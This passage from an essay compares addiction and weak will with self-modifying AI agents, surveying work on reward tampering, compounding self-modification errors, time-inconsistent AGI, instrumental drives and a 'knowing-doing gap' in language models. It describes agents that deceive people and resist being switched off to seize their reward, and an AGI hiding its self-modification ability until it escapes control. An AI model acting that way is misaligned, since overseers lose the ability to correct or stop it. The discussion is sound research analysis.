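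Tomasik (2014) similarly distinguishes agents that evaluate an action using the utility function they will have afterwards from agents that use the one they have beforehand. The first kind can cheat by rewriting the function. The second kind will see that a fake reward would stop them from improving the world in the ways they care about. Tomasik therefore expects that sophisticated agents will mostly not fake their rewards on purpose, although he calls his argument speculative. Simple agents might do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that stays pressed against a bulb indefinitely.

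*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a less optimistic account of agents trained with rewards. It argues that a simple agent may merely associate reward with doing what people want, but that a smarter one could notice that controlling the reward mechanism would secure the maximum reward in every future task. The smarter agent would then have a reason to deceive people and to stop them from switching it off until it could safely tamper with the mechanism. Both views can be correct, because Tomasik's sophisticated agent cares about the outside world, while this one cares about the reward.

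A robot that wants a high number in its register is less like an alcoholic than it seems, because it gets exactly what it wants when it increases the number. It has defeated its designers' purpose, as a person on the Pill defeats the evolved function of sex, but it hasn't failed by its own standards. If it resembles any addict, it is Frankfurt's willing addict. An alcoholic who has resolved to stop and pours a drink anyway acts against his own judgement, so a model of him has to include an agent that doesn't always choose what it judges best.

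### Small errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps Everitt and colleagues' model but drops the assumption that the agent is perfect. Its agents can go wrong in four ways: by not always choosing the best action, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discounting the future too heavily.

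The agent that errs in choosing has correct knowledge, but its choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one available. This ε covers the whole future, discounted to the moment of choosing. Suppose that by step *t*, after many changes to itself, the agent is set to lose an amount *L* from then on. At step 1 this loss is *t* − 1 steps away, so it counts for only γ^(*t*−1)*L*. The first choice can cost at most ε in total, so

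γ^(*t*−1)*L* ≤ ε, and therefore *L* ≤ ε/γ^(*t*−1).

The agent also can't lose more than there is to gain, so its worst-case loss is

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function is different. If the function is off by up to ε at each step, the agent can misjudge the value of a whole plan by up to ε/(1 − γ). It might overrate a bad plan by this much and underrate a good plan by the same amount, so it can lose at most

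2ε/(1 − γ).

This formula doesn't contain *t*, so the bound never grows. The table compares the two when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Worst-case loss from errors in choosing | Worst-case loss from wrong utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 0.2 |
| 67 and later | 10 | 0.2 |

The agent that errs in choosing starts better but can lose everything by step 67. The first row isn't quite a fair comparison, because ε is a total for one agent and an error per step for the other. The difference is clearer when both start at 0.2, because the agent that errs in choosing can then lose everything by step 39.

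Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound and replaces itself with a new version at every step. With the numbers in the table, every version up to step 66 behaves perfectly, and every version from step 67 on earns nothing. Measured from step 1, the failure is so far away that the loss is just under 0.01, which is within the first version's permitted error, but measured from step 67 the loss is the full 10. If the agent couldn't modify itself, the original chooser would still be in charge at step 67 and would still be within 0.01 of the best.

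Errors of knowledge don't compound in this way. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function never picks a successor that would do worse by that function, so its successors are only as wrong as it is. The same is true of agents with wrong beliefs or discounting.

A constant loss can still be large. If the agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to about 1.7 of a possible 10. If it discounts by 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.95, it can lose about 8.5 of a possible 20, because it may take small pleasures now and give up a more valuable long future.

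Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe worst cases. They let the agent make any change to itself at any time, and they leave out human operators who might notice a problem and correct it. They also assume nothing about the agent's errors except a limit on their size. An agent whose errors were random, or one that could change only small parts of itself, might get worse much more slowly or not at all. They suspect that many realistic models would give similar results in the long run, but they haven't proved it.

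Still, this is the closest formal work comes to supporting the last line of the argument from addiction. The agent knows exactly what it wants and what will happen, but it can still become something that does nothing it originally valued. Whether this is a failure by its own standards depends on why it discounts. If it cares that little about step 67, it has lost almost nothing that matters to it. Tětek and colleagues think the result is serious if someone introduced the discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Heavier discounting lets this happen sooner. With the same ε, the agent could lose everything by step 9 if γ is 0.5, but not until step 918 if γ is 0.99.

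The model also doesn't include a reason for the agent's errors. The agent might see that a change is bad and make it anyway, as a weak-willed person would, or it might lack the time to work out all the consequences, which would be more like a failure of foresight. The agent doesn't reason separately about its own fallibility either. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that did would be more reluctant to modify itself, and leave the question open.

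### Agents whose preferences change as a date approaches

Tětek and colleagues assume that agents discount by the same factor at every step, so their impatient agents still stick to their plans. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that doesn't discount this way. They argue that most ways of discounting lead an agent to reverse its plans, as people with present bias do, and that economists' usual definition of rationality doesn't rule this out.

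Their example uses the same kind of discounting that Soutschek and colleagues assumed for smokers. The agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + *t*, where *t* is the number of days it has to wait. On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday (worth 30/3 = 10) to a reward of 16 on Tuesday (worth 16/2 = 8), but on Tuesday it takes the 16, because the 30 is then worth only 30/2 = 15.

If the agent can rewrite its utility function, it can fix this on Monday by dividing each reward by 1 + *t* + *m* from then on, where *m* is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday *m* is 1, so the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits. This makes its later selves carry out Monday's plans, but it doesn't make Monday's self more patient. If the agent had to choose on Monday between 16 at once and 30 on Tuesday, it would still take the 16.

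One might expect any agent with this ability to use it straight away. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why it might not:

1. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
2. It may not want to. It might dislike changing itself, or one of its goals might conflict with the change. They compare it to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but is sometimes annoyed by how much such people do for strangers. She might refuse to get rid of the annoyance if that meant no longer minding when her husband neglected her.
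3. It may be able to bind its future self in another way.
4. It may hide its ability to modify itself until people can no longer control it.
5. Making the change takes time. In an expanding universe, even a few nanoseconds' delay could put some resources permanently out of its reach.
6. The new rule depends on how much time has passed, which differs between observers who move at very different speeds or are near a black hole. A later self could therefore alter its own preferences by choosing how fast to travel.

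These are possibilities rather than theorems, and Miller and Yampolskiy don't estimate how likely they are. Omohundro would expect more pressure towards consistency, since he thinks a self-improving system would try to remove any irrationality that others might exploit. Bostrom thinks an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit it may have little reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, and the same could be true of its preferences.

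Most of the six reasons don't involve a mistake. An agent whose creators have locked its utility function is like a dieter before semaglutide, and an agent that waits briefly to gather resources may be making a sensible tradeoff.

The third reason carries more risk. To bind its future self, the agent might make that self less intelligent or corrupt the information it receives. The weakened self would know what its past self wanted and that its past self was better at deciding, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a serious mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that this could lead to poor decisions, and that it wouldn't work if the future held too many situations to plan for. The agent would have correctly foreseen its change of mind, but its remedy might do more harm than the impatience.

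The fifth reason could also cause more trouble than Miller and Yampolskiy suggest. If fixing its preferences makes the agent worse off now and better off only later, the inconsistency itself gives the agent a reason to wait. An agent that wrongly expected to make the change tomorrow could put it off every day, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive smoker puts off quitting.

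## Whether the human evidence carries over to other agents

A mathematical model can show what an agent with a certain design would do, but not whether anyone will build one. People with addictions do exist, so it is tempting to argue directly from them to other agents. That argument needs three claims:

1. A person can understand a harm, judge that she should avoid it and still fail to, because her cravings don't depend on her judgement.
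2. Some other agents will also have impulses that don't depend on their judgement.
3. Those impulses will affect how the agents change themselves, as well as what they do from moment to moment.

The studies of drug users and dieters support the first claim for some people on some occasions, but they provide no direct evidence for the other two.

### People as counterexamples

Omohundro argued that AI systems would not only protect their goals but also try to improve themselves, acquire resources and become consistent maximisers of a utility function. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, checked this theory against people. They think it is nearly certain that AI systems *could* develop such drives, but are less sure that most *would*. Some philosophers hold that an AI could have any motivation that a person can have. If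 so, and if these drives are typical of intelligent agents, we would expect most people to have them too.

Many people seldom seem to try to become more rational, and some reject high-powered careers. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. Some people also give up cognitive ability for pleasure, and Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of brain shrinkage in patients with alcoholism as evidence.

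Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the stronger version of Omohundro's theory has a hidden assumption that either superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or ordinary people would also develop these drives if they became superintelligent. They find this plausible but say that Omohundro offers no real evidence for it.

The evidence from human addiction is most relevant to agents that have motives like ours and aren't vastly more intelligent than we are. If AIs will have different motives from people, smokers are a poor guide to them. And if superintelligence would give people a drive to improve themselves, a superintelligent smoker would presumably get rid of her craving.

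When Armstrong and colleagues posted their argument online, one reader replied that the drinkers aren't counterexamples. The reader argued that reasoning well is a means to other ends, so an agent can sensibly give up some of that ability to achieve one of them. Spending money on a holiday doesn't show that a person had no use for money. The reader added that people have short lives and discount the future heavily, so improving themselves benefits them less than it would benefit a machine.

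This seems right about a drinker who thinks the pleasure is worth the damage. It doesn't work for one who keeps drinking even though he judges that it does him more harm than good. But even his case may not refute Omohundro's theory. Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and a man who checks himself into a clinic clearly has some tendency to repair himself, even if his craving is sometimes stronger.

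Asking whether the drinker is maximising a utility function wouldn't help because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, any sequence of decisions maximises some function if the function can be complicated enough. A function that ranks drinking on Tuesday and remorse on Wednesday above everything else would fit his behaviour perfectly, whether or not he was failing by his own standards.

Armstrong and colleagues also doubt that an inconsistent agent would always want to fix its inconsistencies. It might fear that a single-minded version of itself would permanently sacrifice any value missing from its utility function. The inconsistencies might also do it little harm. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't usually let someone exploit the same weakness repeatedly until they have nothing left. An agent could therefore keep a self-control problem for a long time because the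 repair seemed riskier than the problem, though competition with other agents would make this harder.

### Mixed motives

Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four challenges to the framework. The others concern goals that refer to themselves, a problem from physics raised by Max Tegmark, and moral realism (the view that there are moral facts). Häggström considers the criticisms "far from conclusive" and presents them as reasons for caution and more work. A Philosophical Disquisitions podcast interview about the paper, *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), covers topics including incoherent goals and problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals.

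The reply about drinking depends on that distinction. In people, means often turn into ends. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe someone who drives to a shop only because she needs groceries. After a hundred trips she may have grown fond of the route, and she may miss it if she moves to another city.

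Drugs can have a similar effect with worse results. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, in a post comparing addicts with AI systems, describe how people may first use a drug to relieve pain or lose their inhibitions and later come to want it for its own sake. A drinker who has come to want alcohol this way may be giving up a means for an end, but he acquired the end by accident. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' model couldn't acquire a goal by accident, because their utility functions change only when they choose to change them. An agent that learned what to value from what had worked in the past might.

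In the blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, Häggström (2014) asked what follows if human values are fundamentally incoherent. If they are, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a person with an addiction has failed by her own standards. If a smoker wants to quit when she thinks about it at noon, wants to smoke at midnight, and has equally good reasons both times, it is arbitrary to call only the noon view her considered judgement. Most smokers are probably not like this, since they regret ever starting, but an artificial agent could be.

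### How a trained system could become weak-willed

The second claim, that other agents will have impulses independent of their judgement, needs a mechanism, because most machines have no hunger or dopamine. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests one, that an AI might acquire reflexes before it learns to plan. Training repeatedly adjusts the system towards whatever scores better on some task. At first the planner does worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system learns a policy for when to use each that heavily favours the reflexes.

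As the planner improves, more training should shift control towards it. But engineers may stop training before the shift is complete, and even a well-trained system might sometimes act on reflex. The post predicts that single-minded AIs will probably exist eventually, but weak-willed ones might come first.

A reflex could therefore outlast the bad planning that once made it useful, much as a taste for food can outlast poor information in Samuelson and Swinkels' model. But the post's author offers this as a best guess, based partly on what struggling for willpower feels like, and isn't sure the story is true even of people.

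The mechanism also gives less support to the third claim, that impulses will affect how agents change themselves. A reflex needs a trigger, and an agent rewriting its own goals would probably work slowly and deliberately, which is more like signing up for a clinic than reaching for a cigarette. People who order lunch before they are hungry choose somewhat better than people who order on the spot, and an agent planning a change to itself might have the same advantage. It would lose this advantage if changing itself also brought an immediate reward, as taking a drug does.

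One participant in an online discussion of goal-directed AI gave another reason why a planner might not stay in charge. Theories of rational agents usually assume that an agent can choose anything without losing control of its own mind, and that keeping control takes no resources. Neither is true of people or organisations. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose office, and a person who chooses a strict diet may lose control of what she eats. A company that hires brilliant young scientists may have to spend a good deal to stop them from disrupting its goals.

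The participant guessed that even a powerful AI able to modify itself would need effort to control its impulses. Intelligence is useful mainly because it lets an agent discover things it didn't expect, and an agent can't fully prepare for an idea it hasn't had yet. Some of those ideas might destabilise its plans or goals. The participant was unsure about this, and nobody has shown how much effort self-control would take. But Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent is safe assumes that it takes none. If it does take effort, an agent might foresee an impulse perfectly and still sensibly decide that controlling it wasn't worthwhile.

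### Weak wills and unwanted goals

People who say that an AI might "change itself badly" often confuse two possibilities. The AI may fail to act on its own considered goals, or it may act on them perfectly when they aren't what its maker wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would correct flaws in its reasoning but keep its goals. Like Omohundro, they expect an AI to judge any change to its goals by its current preferences. Suppose it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Even if it understood exactly what its makers intended, it would keep this goal, because having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes. But it would correct a tendency to make overconfident predictions, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal.

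An AI that reflects on its own traits could also remove some that its makers valued. People are fond of their curiosity, but *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that has no such attachment. It might treat curiosity as a crude substitute for calculating which information is worth having, and delete it once it could do the calculation. Its makers might think this was a terrible change, but the AI would have made no mistake by its own standards.

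Addiction is evidence only for the first conclusion, that an agent may fail to act on its own goals. Human evolution provides some evidence for the second. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people prefer loving a few children to spending all their time donating sperm or eggs, although donating would spread more of their genes. These people, like those who use contraception, are acting quite successfully on their own goals.

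The two conclusions also have different implications for safety. Repeatedly failing to act on its goals would make an AI less dangerous if the goals were bad, but more dangerous if they were good.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises the argument from unwanted goals in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He questions how closely AI training resembles natural selection. Evolution couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's motivations.

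He also argues that an AI can be safe without having exactly the right goals. He grants that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could might create a world with almost no value. But he would prefer to build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. Quite strange motives would be acceptable in such a system, as long as it behaved safely in the situations it actually met. He compares it to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no person would but is still reliable enough to use.

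Weakness of will matters more under Carlsmith's approach. A system that relies on refusing certain actions is a little like a former smoker who relies on refusing cigarettes. Even a sincere rejection of deception wouldn't be enough if a trained reflex sometimes overrode it. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work.

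### Where people are a poor model

People can't edit their drives directly, and the closest they come is taking a medicine such as semaglutide. A smoker who could easily delete her craving would have no need to resist it. So self-control may be easier for an agent that can edit its drives than the human evidence suggests. But that ability would let the agent do itself more damage, much faster, than a drug could. Errors can also grow when each version of an agent chooses the next.

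People also share very old reward systems. The opioids and dopamine involved in human appetites have similar roles in rats, so we can learn something about people from experiments on rats. Because people share these systems, the thousands of smokers in surveys are all examples of roughly one design. They provide good evidence about how that design behaves and how much individuals vary, but little about how common weakness of will is among possible minds. Engineers could build an AI with a very different system for learning what to pursue, or with several that conflict.

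Heavy drug use can also damage the brain. A drinker whose reasoning has declined may no longer understand what he is doing to himself, and if so, he isn't an example of someone acting with full foresight. His decline also limits how much harm he can do to other people.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner discuss this limit in their comparison of addicts with deceptive AI systems. Mir-Montazeri, a doctor who has worked on a psychiatric ward, describes a composite patient called Dave who started using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14. Dave repeatedly comes home in tears and asks to sleep on the couch. His family takes him in, believing he has changed, and a few days later he disappears with their money and anything else he can carry. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that people like Dave have an incentive to deceive. His family and doctors control things he needs, such as shelter and prescriptions, and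 they won't help him if they think he wants to keep using, so he has to seem to share their goals.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think that addicts pursue three of the five intermediate goals that Bostrom expects of intelligent agents with widely differing aims. Addicts gather resources, find better ways of getting what they want and, in a loose sense, preserve their goals, since the company of other users keeps drawing them back to the drug. They don't try to become more intelligent, and their thinking tends to get worse as the addiction progresses. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that this decline limits the harm an addict can do, and that an AI has no such limit by default.

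That seems right about an AI that changes only its goals, since it could become worse for everyone else without becoming less capable. An AI that carelessly damaged its own ability to plan would be limited in much the same way as Dave. But the rest of the comparison depends on addicts pursuing drugs single-mindedly, and many don't. Hart's crack users chose a few dollars over cocaine, and people who enter treatment or take naltrexone are trying to lose the goal they are supposed to preserve in the comparison. The comparison best fits Frankfurt's willing addict, who gets what he wants at other people's expense. He is more like an AI with goals that other people don't want it to have than one with a weak will.

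Dave may not be lying. People who aren't craving a drug underestimate how strong the craving will be, so he could mean his promise on the night he comes home and still leave with the television on Thursday. To his family, a sincere promise that he breaks looks the same as a lie, and they would be wise to lock up their valuables either way. But if he is sincere, he might accept a commitment device that a liar would have no use for, such as handing over his bank card.

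### Language models that don't follow their own calculations

Researchers have started to test whether AI systems act on what they correctly state. In 2024, two groups found that language models could describe a task or the consequences of their actions, but often couldn't use this knowledge when they had to act. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, who also studied language models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), call this the "knowing-doing gap".

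They measured it with a game in which a model repeatedly chooses one of several coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, and the aim is to earn as much as possible in 50 turns. Pressing the button that has paid best so far is tempting, but another might be better. A standard way to balance the two is to give each button a score, such as

average payment so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

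where *t* is the number of turns so far and *n* is how often the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 turns a player has pressed green ten times, for an average of 0.6, and blue twice, for an average of 0.4. Green's score is about 1.37 and blue's is about 2.13, so the player should press blue, because she still knows so little about it. She should try any button she hasn't pressed before relying on the scores at all.

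Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, to write out a method of this kind, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. But when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). By the researchers' definitions, these two choices can differ only when the right button is one the model hasn't tried. So the model often calculated that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one.

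The models may simply be copying their earlier choices, although this looks a little like present bias, since the familiar button offers a better-known reward now and the new one offers information that is useful later. When the researchers filled the record of earlier turns with repeated presses of one button, the smallest model tested copied the most frequent choice up to 96% of the time, even if that button had given poor rewards. An appetite for reward wouldn't produce that. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying is left over from training on text. The 27B model copied in only 14% of cases but still explored too little.

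The remedies also differ from those that help people. When the researchers made the 27B model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as possible. They also trained smaller models by rewarding them for good results, and the smallest then tried more buttons. Adding a bonus for trying new ones raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say training narrows the knowing-doing gap, although most of the results they describe are about exploration and earnings.

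These are small models from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues say the most capable models still need to be studied. The result shows that a system can state the right action but take another, which supports part of the second claim. It doesn't show that anything in the model resembles a craving. The researchers gave the model its goal, and the model may have produced the correct calculation without judging what to do, like an actor reciting lines in Aristotle's comparison. The experiment also didn't test whether the model departs from its stated action more often when the familiar button gives a larger reward, as one would expect of a temptation.

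Schmied and colleagues chose the remedy for the model by imposing a rule that made it try every button. A closer parallel to Schilbach's rickshaw drivers would be to let models decide before the game whether to accept that rule, even though it would reduce their earnings, and test whether the models that need it are more likely to accept it.
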